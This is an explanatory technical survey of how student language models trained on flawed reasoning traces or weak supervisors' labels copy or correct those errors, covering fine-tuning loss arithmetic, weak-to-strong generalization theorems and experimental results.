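# Whether strong models copy or discard the errors in flawed reasoning traces

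## Flawed reasoning traces and what a student model can do with them

When a problem takes several steps, current language models usually write the steps out before giving an answer. These written steps are called a *reasoning trace*, or "chain of thought". Developers also use traces for training. They collect worked solutions from people or from another model, the *teacher*, and train a *student* model to reproduce them. Large collections of traces tend to contain mistakes, such as arithmetic errors, misread questions, and steps that do not follow from earlier ones. The student may learn to make the same mistakes, or it may learn to reason well despite them.

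This matters most where the student is, or could become, better at the task than whoever trains it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) argued that people will eventually be training models more capable than themselves. If a future model produces a million lines of complicated code, no human reviewer can reliably tell whether the code is safe or does what the user asked. They proposed studying a smaller version of the problem, in which a small model takes the human's place and supplies the labels that train a larger one. The small model is a weak *supervisor* of a strong student. A supervisor is any source of a training signal, such as traces, labels or rewards, so a teacher is one kind of supervisor. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues treat this setting as an open research problem. As an example of the gap in size, Anthropic's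 *Automated Alignment Researchers* uses a teacher with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a student with 4 billion.

Errors that nobody notices are especially difficult to handle. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts that when AI agents do safety research, their mistakes will tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that humans may be unable to evaluate some of their arguments. Human feedback on this work would then also contain errors. If a student model copied those errors, it would inherit its supervisor's limits. It could do better by overriding them, but it might also override what the supervisor wanted.

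### How training on traces works

Supervised fine-tuning takes an existing model and trains it further to predict example texts token by token. For a problem $x$ and a target text $y$ of $T$ tokens (the trace, then the answer), the loss, which is the quantity that training makes smaller, is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the next target token, given the problem and the previous target tokens. A token in a false step has the same weight in the sum as a token in a sound one. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) also criticizes the loss for not distinguishing core steps from filler.

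Suppose the target text contains "4 × 6 = 26", each number is one token, and before training the student gives 24 a probability of 0.90 at that point and 26 a probability of 0.02. The loss at this token is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9, whereas it would be about 0.1 if the target were 24. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the gradient for each candidate token's score as the token's probability, minus 1 if that token is the target. An update moves each score against its gradient, so it raises the score of 26 in proportion to 0.98 and lowers the score of 24 in proportion to 0.90. On a correct trace, it would raise the score of 24 in proportion to only 0.10. The loss weights right and wrong steps equally, but the wrong step moves the student further because the student did not expect it.

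A developer who knows where the mistakes are can exclude them from the training loss. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a scheme that leaves a wrong first attempt in the text as context but masks its tokens, so the student trains only on the critique and the revision. This requires a reliable way to find the mistake, which a weak supervisor may lack.

### One problem, four traces

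Suppose a baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 9 rolls. How many rolls are left?

| Version | Trace | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 × 6 = 24 rolls in all. 24 − 9 = 15 rolls left. | 15 |
| Local error | 4 × 6 = 26 rolls in all. 24 − 9 = 15 rolls left. | 15 |
| Carried-forward error | 4 × 6 = 26 rolls in all. 26 − 9 = 17 rolls left. | 17 |
| Bad reasoning, right answer | A tray holds 6 rolls and the baker sells 9. 6 + 9 = 15 rolls left. | 15 |

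A *local error* is a mistake in one step that later steps do not use. The false 26 is harmless because the next line uses 24. A mistake in the last line, such as 24 − 9 = 14, would also be local but would make the answer wrong, so a wrong answer is not enough to identify which kind of error produced it. In the *carried-forward error*, the second line subtracts correctly from a wrong number, so a student trained on this trace learns from one wrong calculation and one correct one. The last trace contains no arithmetic mistake, but it adds the number of rolls in one tray to the number sold, which is irrelevant to the question, and reaches the correct answer of 15 by coincidence.

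Real models do sometimes reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen et al., 2025) illustrates one type with a solution that cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get the correct answer, 1/4. In *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal et al., 2025), a model counting the ways to choose a programme of courses counts some of them twice but still reaches the correct total of 9.

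Carried-forward errors are easy to create. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) sorted a model's failed solutions to school maths problems into six error types, such as a wrong operator, a forgotten step or an unexplained number. They then wrote a program that inserts one of these errors into a correct solution and recalculates everything after it. In some versions they restored the right answer at the end of the flawed trace, and in others they attached a wrong answer to a sound trace, which shows that a trace and its answer can be right or wrong independently.

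Developers mostly check only the answer. *Answer filtering* keeps a trace if its final answer is correct and discards it otherwise, and *Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes it as standard practice. Of the baker's four traces, the filter removes the one with the carried-forward error and keeps two others that are not correct derivations. Chandra and colleagues read ten wrong-answer and ten right-answer traces from one model and judged that six of the wrong-answer traces had only minor faults and four of the right-answer traces were fundamentally flawed. The sample is tiny, but the result is what one would expect from a filter that checks only answers. Not every developer uses the filter. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that in OpenThoughts, a project that builds open training data for reasoning, answer checking helped at 32 billion parameters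 and hurt at 7 billion, and that the project's third data set leaves it out.

### What the student may do with the errors

If every training trace multiplies wrongly in the same way, the error is *systematic*, meaning that anyone who knew the pattern could predict it from the problem. A student that copies the error will get new problems wrong in the predicted way, answering 17 for the baker's rolls, while one that discards it will write 24 and continue correctly, even though no training trace did. If the teacher's errors follow no pattern, a new problem gives no cue about which error to make, so the most a student can copy is the teacher's approximate error rate.

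A student may also learn only the form of the reasoning, meaning the layout, the step-by-step structure and the position of the answer. Misra and colleagues built traces that contain almost nothing else. Each is three lines long and has a single sum, and in one version the sum is nonsense, such as 655 + 115 = 26. After fine-tuning on eight of these nonsense traces, followed by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for right answers), their student solved 69.30% of the school problems, against 35.00% for reinforcement learning alone, even though the traces could not have taught it how to add.

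Training on flawed traces may also make the student worse in ways that do not resemble the teacher's mistakes. When Misra and colleagues fine-tuned models on datasets in which every example was corrupt, average accuracy was 13.80%, compared with 43.61% after training on correct traces, both with two attempts per problem. The untrained model had scored 21.99% with a single attempt, and a second attempt cannot lower a score, so the corrupt data made the students less accurate than they were before training. But a student that reproduced the planted errors and one that failed in unrelated ways would both score badly, so telling them apart requires looking at which wrong answers they give.

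### What each measurement can show

Final-answer accuracy is the easiest measure to use and often the only one. Chandra and colleagues rely on it because nobody can read every output by hand. It shows whether a student model got better or worse at producing answers, but not whether the student copied or discarded the errors in the traces.

The clearest demonstration is *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), in which Jiang, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter student on a stronger teacher's answers to medical exam questions. The student's accuracy, taking the majority vote of 64 attempts, rose from 74.7% to 84.4%, but the share of its reasoning steps that a separate model flagged for factual errors also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%. The share in the teacher's own traces was 17.3%, so copying cannot account for the increase. Jiang and colleagues' interpretation is that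 the student learned to write like an expert without the knowledge to back each claim. The accuracy gain came largely from questions where the right option had already been the student's second choice before training, which was true of 123 of the 159 questions on which the vote changed from wrong to right. The exact error percentages depend on the judge, though a clinical expert who reviewed 150 steps blind put the three sets of traces in the same order. The effect did not appear on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions with short explanations.

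*Trace validity*, meaning whether the steps are a correct derivation for the problem posed, is a more direct measure, but someone or something has to check the steps. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used artificial word problems for which a program has a record of every quantity and what it depends on. The program checks whether each step uses only quantities already defined, has the right inputs and has correct arithmetic, and whether the trace ends at the quantity the problem requires. The researchers trained small models only on valid traces. On problems longer than any in training, up to 31.6% of correct answers came with an invalid trace, and over half of those traces looked valid until the program compared them with the problem. Because these models had no flawed traces to copy, an invalid trace is weak evidence of copying unless it contains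 the teacher's particular mistake.

Standards of validity also differ. Puduppully and colleagues' program rejects a step that reads the wrong quantity, even if that quantity equals the right one, whereas the human annotators in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) may overlook minor errors that do not affect the answer. The program would reject the baker's trace with the local error, but the annotators would probably accept it.

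The most direct test for copying is how often the student agrees with the supervisor on questions the supervisor got wrong. Burns and colleagues report this alongside overall agreement, the share of all test questions on which the two give the same answer. The test is more informative when there are more possible answers. Their language tasks had only two options each, so a student that also erred on a question the supervisor got wrong had to agree with it, whatever caused the error. In the rolls problem, where the answer could be any number, a student that repeats the supervisor's wrong answer of 17 gives much stronger reason to suspect copying.

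Even when a student's errors match its supervisor's, the student may have made the same errors before training. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Only agreement beyond what the student and supervisor had before training therefore counts as copying.

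### The comparisons an experiment needs

The untrained student is thus the starting point for every measure, including accuracy, but comparing against it can overstate the benefit of training. Tian and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, and the untrained model scored 0.47%. Random guessing would score far higher, so the model was most likely failing to give its answers in the form the scoring program expected. Fine-tuning only on wrong-answer traces from maths problems raised the score to 36.22%. Much of that rise may have come from learning the answer format, and that gain would have appeared whether or not the student also absorbed the mistakes.

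Comparing students trained on flawed and correct traces shows how much the errors harm learning, provided both sets of traces come from the same source. One of Chandra and colleagues' students, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2B, scored 19% on the MATH benchmark of competition problems after training on a larger model's wrong-answer traces, and 23% after training on the same model's right-answer traces. This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the errors. The student scored only 17% after training on correct human-written solutions, but that doesn't show the errors are harmless or useful, because the human solutions also differed from the model's traces in style.

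Experimenters easily forget to include a baseline student trained only on questions and answers, without traces. Models can often reach an answer without writing any reasoning. When Mang and colleagues made a model of 4 billion parameters answer competition problems directly, the right answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for between 33% and 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. A student may therefore learn from the answers and write the trace without using it. Puduppully and colleagues trained one model on traces that belonged to other problems, and it answered 81.7% of the questions correctly, but the model they trained on answers alone scored 87.6%, and the one trained on correct traces scored 100%. On problems with 20 operations, after training on problems with at most 15, the model trained on correct traces still solved 83.3%. The other two scored 16.5% and 18.0%,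 barely above the roughly 15% that a program would get by always answering zero.

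## What the training objective predicts about copying errors

The fine-tuning loss already implies something about copied mistakes, before anyone runs an experiment. Take one position in a trace, with the problem and the earlier tokens fixed. If the teacher writes token $y$ there with probability $q(y)$ and the student gives it probability $p_\theta(y)$, the student's average loss at that position is

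$$-\sum_y q(y)\log p_\theta(y) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ depends only on the teacher. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the student reproduces the teacher's probabilities, including those of its mistakes. If the teacher makes a particular mistake 5% of the time, the ideal student gives it a probability of 5%.

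Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved that a student at this minimum cannot beat its best teacher if it samples from its own distribution, because its expected score is the average of its teachers' scores. But developers can lower the *temperature*, which shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. Near zero, the student almost always writes its most likely token, so the 5% slip disappears.

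### Random errors are outvoted

This calculation is derived from the loss, not from an experiment. Suppose someone takes correct traces and, with probability $p$, replaces each digit with a random digit from 0 to 9. The random digit is correct one time in ten, so the correct digit appears with probability $(1-p) + 0.1p = 1 - 0.9p$, and each of the nine wrong digits appears with probability $0.1p$.

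| Replacement probability $p$ | Correct digit | Each wrong digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At $p = 0.7$, 63% of the digits in the training text are wrong, yet the correct digit is still five times as likely as any other. A student that matched these probabilities and always wrote the most likely digit would make no digit errors. The correct digit's probability exceeds that of each other digit by $1 - p$, which reaches zero only at $p = 1$.

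Zhang and colleagues proved a general version, in which a single expert answers at random some of the time and optimally otherwise. A student trained on this expert outperforms it at any low enough temperature. They tested the idea with 50-million-parameter chess models trained on online games between players below a rating ceiling. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. The model with a ceiling of 1500 did not surpass its players. Zhang and colleagues connect this to a lack of diversity in its data, which matters because voting removes only the mistakes that players do not share.

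The argument depends on how the student generates text. At temperature 1, a student trained with $p = 0.1$ would get ten digits in a row right only 39% of the time ($0.91^{10}$). The argument also assumes that the errors are independent of each other and of the problem. Less obviously, it assumes that the student can combine evidence across problems. Training sets seldom repeat a problem many times, so correct digits in one multiplication can outweigh errors in another only if the student treats both as cases of the same rule.

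The student also needs more examples when the traces are noisier. *CoT Information* (2025) measures how well one noisy observation separates two candidate values. For this type of noise, it obtains $(1-e)\ln(1 + N(1-e)/e)$, where $N$ is the number of possible symbols and $e$ is the error level. With ten digits, this is 4.1 at $e = 0.1$ and 0.5 at $e = 0.7$, so the noisier traces would require roughly eight times as many examples.

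### Systematic errors are learned

Now suppose a teacher multiplies correctly except that it always writes 7 × 8 = 54. In the training text, 54 follows "7 × 8 =" with probability 1. Because the correct answer never appears there, lowering the temperature doesn't remove the error.

Picking the most likely token can amplify a systematic error. If the teacher wrongly writes 54 in 60% of cases and 56 in the rest, a student that samples will be wrong 60% of the time, but one that always writes its most likely token will be wrong every time. The error rate alone is therefore a poor predictor of the student's accuracy. The student can eliminate random errors that affect 63% of digits, yet always repeat an identical error that the teacher makes in 60% of cases. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning with majority votes as the reward, where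 the direction of each update depends more on the structure of the errors than on their rate.

The distinction is less clear for real supervisors. A weak model that always gives its most likely answer will give the same input the same label every time, so all of its errors are predictable from the input. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) therefore argue against treating such labels as noisy, since no random process corrupts them. A student with enough capacity and data could in principle learn all of these errors. Burns and colleagues nevertheless found that strong students outperformed their weak supervisors, and researchers have proved several theorems to try to explain why.

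### Errors that the student cannot represent

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied models that predict a number and train with squared loss. They define the distance $d$ between two functions as the average squared difference between their outputs. Let $w$ be the weak supervisor, $t$ the truth, and $V$ the set of functions that fine-tuning could turn the student into. Training on the supervisor's labels takes the student to $s$, the function in $V$ nearest to $w$. The theorem assumes that $V$ contains the truth and is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in $V$ is also in $V$. This holds if developers fine-tune only the last linear layer of a network. Then

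$$d(s,t) \le d(w,t) - d(s,w)$$

The student's error is smaller than the supervisor's by at least the amount of their disagreement, which Charikar and colleagues call the *misfit*.

The proof is geometric. Expanding the square gives

$$d(w,t) = d(w,s) + d(s,t) + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(t-s)(s-w)]$$

so it is enough to show that the last term is not negative. Start at $s$ and move a small fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards $t$. Convexity keeps the new point inside $V$, and $s$ is already the point of $V$ nearest to $w$, so the move cannot bring the student closer to $w$. The squared distance to $w$ changes by $2\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[(t-s)(s-w)] + \lambda^2 d(s,t)$. When $\lambda$ is tiny the first part dominates, so it cannot be negative. Geometrically, the triangle joining $w$, $s$ and $t$ has an angle of at least 90 degrees at $s$, and Pythagoras' theorem does the rest.

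For example, suppose $V$ is flat, like a plane, and the supervisor's squared error is 5, of which 1 comes from a component in the plane and 4 from a component at right angles to it. The student then has a squared error of 1 and a misfit of 4. If the plane contained the supervisor's function, the misfit would be zero and the student would copy the function with all its errors, as with 7 × 8 = 54. The guaranteed improvement comes entirely from errors the student cannot fit.

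In Charikar and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data and molecular properties, the gain roughly equaled the misfit. For one set of molecules, they trained students on eight supervisors and subtracted each misfit from the supervisor's error to estimate the student's error. The student with the lowest estimate, 0.90, was also the best, with an actual error of 1.07. The actual error can exceed the estimate when the student cannot represent the truth exactly.

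The original theorem does not cover classification, which is closer to choosing a token. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends it to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy, the loss used in fine-tuning. It also relaxes the convexity assumption by letting the student be a weighted average of $k$ models, which adds an error term that shrinks as $k$ grows. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) obtains the gain without assuming convexity when the student is close to the average of the teachers that might have produced it.

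Disagreement is not always a good sign. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) derive the exact error of students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels. When training amounts to a projection, as in the example of the plane, the student fully inherits the supervisor's errors that it can represent and drops the rest. It also has whatever error it would have had after training on true labels. In two of their examples, the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Li and Cai also construct two situations in which every supervisor and student gives the same outputs in one as in the other, yet training on the same supervisor reduces the error by 3 in the first and increases it by 1 in the second. Nobody could tell which situation they were in without some correct labels or other knowledge of the truth.

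Oliveira and Paquette (2026) studied simplified networks in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*. They found settings in which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error tenfold cuts the student's a hundredfold. They also found settings with no improvement. According to *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a student in linear regression can filter out a teacher's high-variance noise, but what the teacher structurally lacks limits how well the student can do.

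### Errors that are costly to copy

A large language model can probably represent most of a small model's errors, so an inability to fit them explains at most part of why it might discard them. Lang and colleagues propose another mechanism, in which copying one mistake may force the large model to make others.

Their theorem uses a notion of *neighbours*, meaning similar inputs such as paraphrases of the same review. A student is *robust* at an input if it gives the input and its neighbours the same label. The data must also satisfy an *expansion* condition with a constant $c$. Roughly, any large enough group of correctly labelled examples must have neighbours among the mislabelled ones, and the share of the mislabelled examples that it reaches must exceed $c$ times the group's share of the correctly labelled ones. Suppose that the supervisor mislabels a fraction $\alpha$ of a class, below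 one half, that the student disagrees with the supervisor's labels at rate $m$, and that it fails to be robust on a fraction $\rho$ of inputs. If $m$ and $\rho$ are small enough, the student's true error in that class is at most

$$m + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,\rho$$

Without expansion, the only guarantee is that the error is at most $m + \alpha$. With expansion, if $c = 1$, the supervisor's error rate is 20%, and a fully robust student rejects 20% of the labels, the bound is 10%, half the supervisor's error rate.

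Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews. Their supervisor was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if it occurred less often, and gave no label if the counts were equal. A student that only weighs individual words can copy this rule perfectly by ignoring all other words. The researchers instead trained a linear classifier on the output of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into vectors reflecting its meaning. This student corrected many of the rule's errors on negative reviews, where the rule was wrong 11% of the time and the student 4%, in the worst of five runs. It kept the errors on positive reviews, where the measured expansion was much weaker (0.50 against 0.85) and the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student 35%.

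Extending the idea to arithmetic suggests that a student might not readily copy some systematic errors after all. If the teacher writes 7 × 8 = 54 but gets 8 × 7 and 56 ÷ 7 right, a student that represents these as related facts could not easily learn the error without getting worse at the others. If the teacher also writes 8 × 7 = 54 and 54 ÷ 7 = 8, the related examples all reinforce the error. Students should therefore learn consistent misconceptions more easily than isolated ones.

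### Pretraining and the order of learning

Pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, largely determines which problems a student treats as related. Burns and colleagues argued informally that a strong pretrained model already represents the task well, so the supervisor only has to elicit an ability the model already has. On this view, pretraining acts as a prior, a set of expectations that the fine-tuning data have to overcome.

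A repeated error may quickly overcome even a strong prior. Suppose a student starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that its teacher makes occasional random slips rather than always writing 54 for 7 × 8, and that a teacher making random slips would write 54 one time in a hundred. Each 54 the student sees shifts the odds by a factor of 100, so after two of them the odds should be 10 to 1 that the error is systematic. Fine-tuning is not exact Bayesian updating, but the example shows why a repeated error is much stronger evidence of a systematic mistake than the same number of unrelated errors.

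Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analysed a simplified nonlinear model in which pretraining places the student near the truth. Their bound on the student's error starts high and falls towards a floor with two parts. One part shrinks with smaller training steps. The other grows with the square of the supervisor's *bias*, the error that remains after averaging over all inputs, and more data from the same supervisor does not remove it. In this model, a student that starts from random parameters fails even with correct labels.

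They then fine-tuned students from 154 pretraining checkpoints of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, using labels from models of about a billion parameters. Students from roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints did not surpass their supervisor. Students from later checkpoints did, and their performance then levelled off. The students judged which response was more helpful or harmless, and only a linear layer on top of each student was trainable, so the result may not carry over to reasoning traces.

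Awano and Suzuki (2026) proved in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that weak supervision can bring out a feature that pretraining has only narrowed down to a small set of directions. They guarantee only that the student's error falls to roughly the weak model's own, which does not prove that the student surpasses its supervisor on the task.

Training time also matters, because networks tend to fit regular patterns before exceptions. In Yao and colleagues' synthetic runs of 2,000 steps, well-initialised students quickly became more accurate than the supervisor, then slowly drifted back towards its level of error. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found the same order in small networks with abundant data, where early training corrects wrong labels and overtraining can then make the student worse. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*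 (2026) argues that when language models train by reinforcement learning on partly wrong answer keys, correct answers become more likely early in training, even for the mislabelled problems. This helps reconcile the loss with the observed corrections, because the minimum of the loss is where unlimited training would end, and developers usually stop well before that.

### Traces with many steps

Most of these theorems concern one output per input, whereas each token in a trace depends on the tokens before it. Much of the theory of learning from traces also assumes that the traces contain no errors. For example, Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, train several students on random resamples of the data and let them vote on every token, so that the number of examples they need no longer depends on the length of the trace.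 The vote removes the students' own mistakes, but it would not remove an error shared by the teacher's traces, because all the students would learn it.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) analyze whole sequences in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. If the student can represent the teacher, then with enough data its distribution over complete traces approaches the teacher's, however long the traces are, so length alone doesn't prevent the student from copying errors. If the student can't represent the teacher, its squared distance from the teacher can grow in proportion to the length, even when a much closer model was available. Misfit between student and teacher helps the student in Charikar and colleagues' theorem, but over hundreds of tokens it may instead build up until the student's traces resemble neither the teacher's nor correct ones.

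Longer traces can also make the correct rule easier to recover, even when errors carry forward. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) studied a puzzle in which the answer depends on whether a hidden set of $k$ bits contains an odd number of 1s. The trace keeps a running answer and adds one hidden bit at a time. Each step has probability $\eta$ of introducing an error, and every later step builds on the wrong value. With ten hidden bits and $\eta = 0.1$, the final answer is right only 55% of the time, which is close to chance. But comparing each step with the one before it cancels the earlier errors, so 90% of these comparisons are correct. Joshi and colleagues proved that an algorithm built on such comparisons finds the hidden bits whenever $\eta$ is below one half. The number of traces their proof requires grows as $1/(1-2\eta)^2$, so it is 16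 times larger at $\eta = 0.4$ than at $\eta = 0.1$. They designed this algorithm for the puzzle and trained their transformers only on error-free traces, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning a language model on flawed traces would achieve the same.

The correct steps in a wrong-answer trace are still useful examples, so Chandra and colleagues model such traces as mixtures of correct and incorrect steps. In the two-step simulations in *When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (2026), adding noise to the intermediate step increased the relative advantage of learning from steps over learning from final outcomes, because the noise compounds by the time it reaches the answer.

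### Predictions that experiments can test

- If experimenters replace digits at random, a student that writes its most likely token should stay accurate until $p$ is close to 1, while one that samples at temperature 1 should deteriorate steadily. At $p = 1$ a student that had fully learned the training distribution would guess digits. Better accuracy than that would mean that its earlier arithmetic had survived fine-tuning.
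- At the same error rate, systematic errors should do more harm than random ones, and the student's wrong answers should match the teacher's. When one wrong answer competes with the correct one, copying should rise sharply once the wrong answer appears in more than half of the relevant examples.
- Students should correct more errors when pretraining has already given them the relevant ability, and when the teacher handles closely related problems correctly.
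- With longer training on the same flawed traces, agreement with the teacher's errors should eventually rise, even if accuracy improves at first.
- When errors carry forward, a student trained on the steps should cope better than one trained only on the resulting answers, and its advantage should grow with the number of steps. If it does not, the student is probably not learning the steps as separate rules.

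## Wrong labels and wrong rewards without a teacher's reasoning

When a supervisor gives only an answer or a score, the student has no reasoning to imitate. It can still learn the supervisor's errors from the answers, so these experiments show how much students copy and correct errors without flawed traces. Most follow the design that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023.

### A small model's labels

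Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They fine-tuned a small model on the correct labels for half of a dataset, had it label the other half, and fine-tuned a larger model on the result. To find out what the larger model could do with good supervision, they fine-tuned another copy on the correct labels and called its score the ceiling. Their main measure is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

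$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

On the measure performance gap recovered (PGR), a student that copied its supervisor perfectly would score 0, and one that reached the ceiling would score 1. A higher PGR doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate student. In a test on images, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%, so the PGR was 7.6/18.3, or about 42%. A different student was right only 60.7% of the time, but its PGR was 58% because its ceiling was only 63.7%.

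The main experiments used three kinds of task.

| Task | Typical PGR |
|---|---|
| 22 text classification datasets, two options each | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles, where the model gives the best move | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to over 40% when the models were close in size |
| Predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% |

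Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but a very weak supervisor is easy to beat. In chess, some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without training on puzzles. On the preference task, the closest of the three to learning what people want, the researchers first fine-tuned the student on the text of the conversations, without the preferences. This raised the PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points.

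### How much the students copied

If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, they must share a wrong answer on at least 10% of the questions, because they can agree on a correct answer on at most 70%. That is at least a third of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues found that agreement exceeded the supervisor's accuracy on all three tasks, often noticeably. The chess result is the most informative because a position usually allows many wrong moves, which makes it less likely that both models would choose the same one by chance. However, both models could choose the same tempting wrong move even if the student hadn't been trained on the supervisor's labels.

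Larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to fit those errors. The text questions had only two options, so this trend may be partly because larger models already knew more of the answers.

Copying also increased during training, as the theory predicts. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on preferences and 15 on text classification. But finding that moment requires correct labels, which a weak supervisor doesn't have.

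The researchers therefore tried a *confidence loss*, which rewards the student for trusting its own predictions. Let $f$ be the student's probability that the answer is "yes", $w$ the supervisor's, and $\hat f$ the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1. With CE as the cross-entropy, the loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f, w) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

This is equivalent to training on the mixed label $(1-\alpha)w + \alpha\hat f$. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the student's own prediction rounds to "no", then at $\alpha = 0.75$ the label becomes 0.225, and the student learns to keep its answer of "no". The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the label depends mostly on the supervisor at the start.

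With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on text classification from about 25% to nearly 80%. Agreement with the supervisor fell, mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In a few of the best cases, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with its supervisor. Small students did slightly worse with the confidence loss, which makes sense because it reinforces a student's confident mistakes as well as its correct answers. The loss can't transfer directly to reasoning traces. It sets the rounding threshold so that half of each batch rounds to "yes", which is practical only when there are few possible answers.

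A student may also have more information about the correct answers in its internal activations than its answers show. On a subset of the text tasks, the researchers used correct labels to train a linear classifier on each model's activations. The classifier was right 72% of the time on the original model and 78% after the model had been fine-tuned on weak labels, so training on partly wrong labels had made the correct answer easier to read from the activations. The 78% was also noticeably higher than the accuracy of the student's own answers.

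### Errors that are easy or hard to imitate

The same paper tests whether the kind of error matters when the error rate stays the same. In one experiment on science questions, the supervisor and student were both linear classifiers on a language model's activations. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly. The student barely improved on the supervisor. When Burns and colleagues instead trained the student on correct labels, flipping enough of them at random to match the supervisor's error rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

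They then combined the two by adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student recovered roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the flips. It discarded the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the theory of learning from wrong targets predicts.

The researchers repeated the comparison with fine-tuned language models. They started with correct labels and flipped those for random questions, the longest or shortest questions, or the questions on which the ceiling model was most or least confident. The PGR varied widely even though every set had the same number of errors. Students learned to get long questions wrong much faster than they learned the mistakes of a real weak model. With random flips, they often kept improving throughout training.

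In the most extreme version, every prompt included a sentence stating the supervisor's label, so the student could predict the label by reading it. Average PGR dropped from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it dropped from around 0.8 to 0.046, with an uncertainty of 0.108, so there may have been no correction. The student's knowledge of the subject had not changed, but copying had become the easier thing to learn. Burns and colleagues warn that human errors may be similarly easy for future models to predict, because they are pretrained on so much human writing.

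### Later results with labels

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the text experiments with open models, using Qwen1.5 with half a billion parameters as the supervisor and Llama 3 with 8 billion as the student. The student beat the supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. These runs used the confidence loss by default. It beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but a test of the average difference gave p = 0.135, which is weak evidence of a benefit. This is consistent with the original experiments, where the confidence loss helped most when the gap between the models was far larger.

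EleutherAI also tried to clean the labels. In one attempt, the trained student relabelled its own training data and a fresh copy learned from the new labels. In another, EleutherAI removed the 10% of examples where a simple classifier on the student's activations disagreed most with the supervisor. Neither method consistently helped. Ordinary training may have already brought out most of what the student knew about these tasks.

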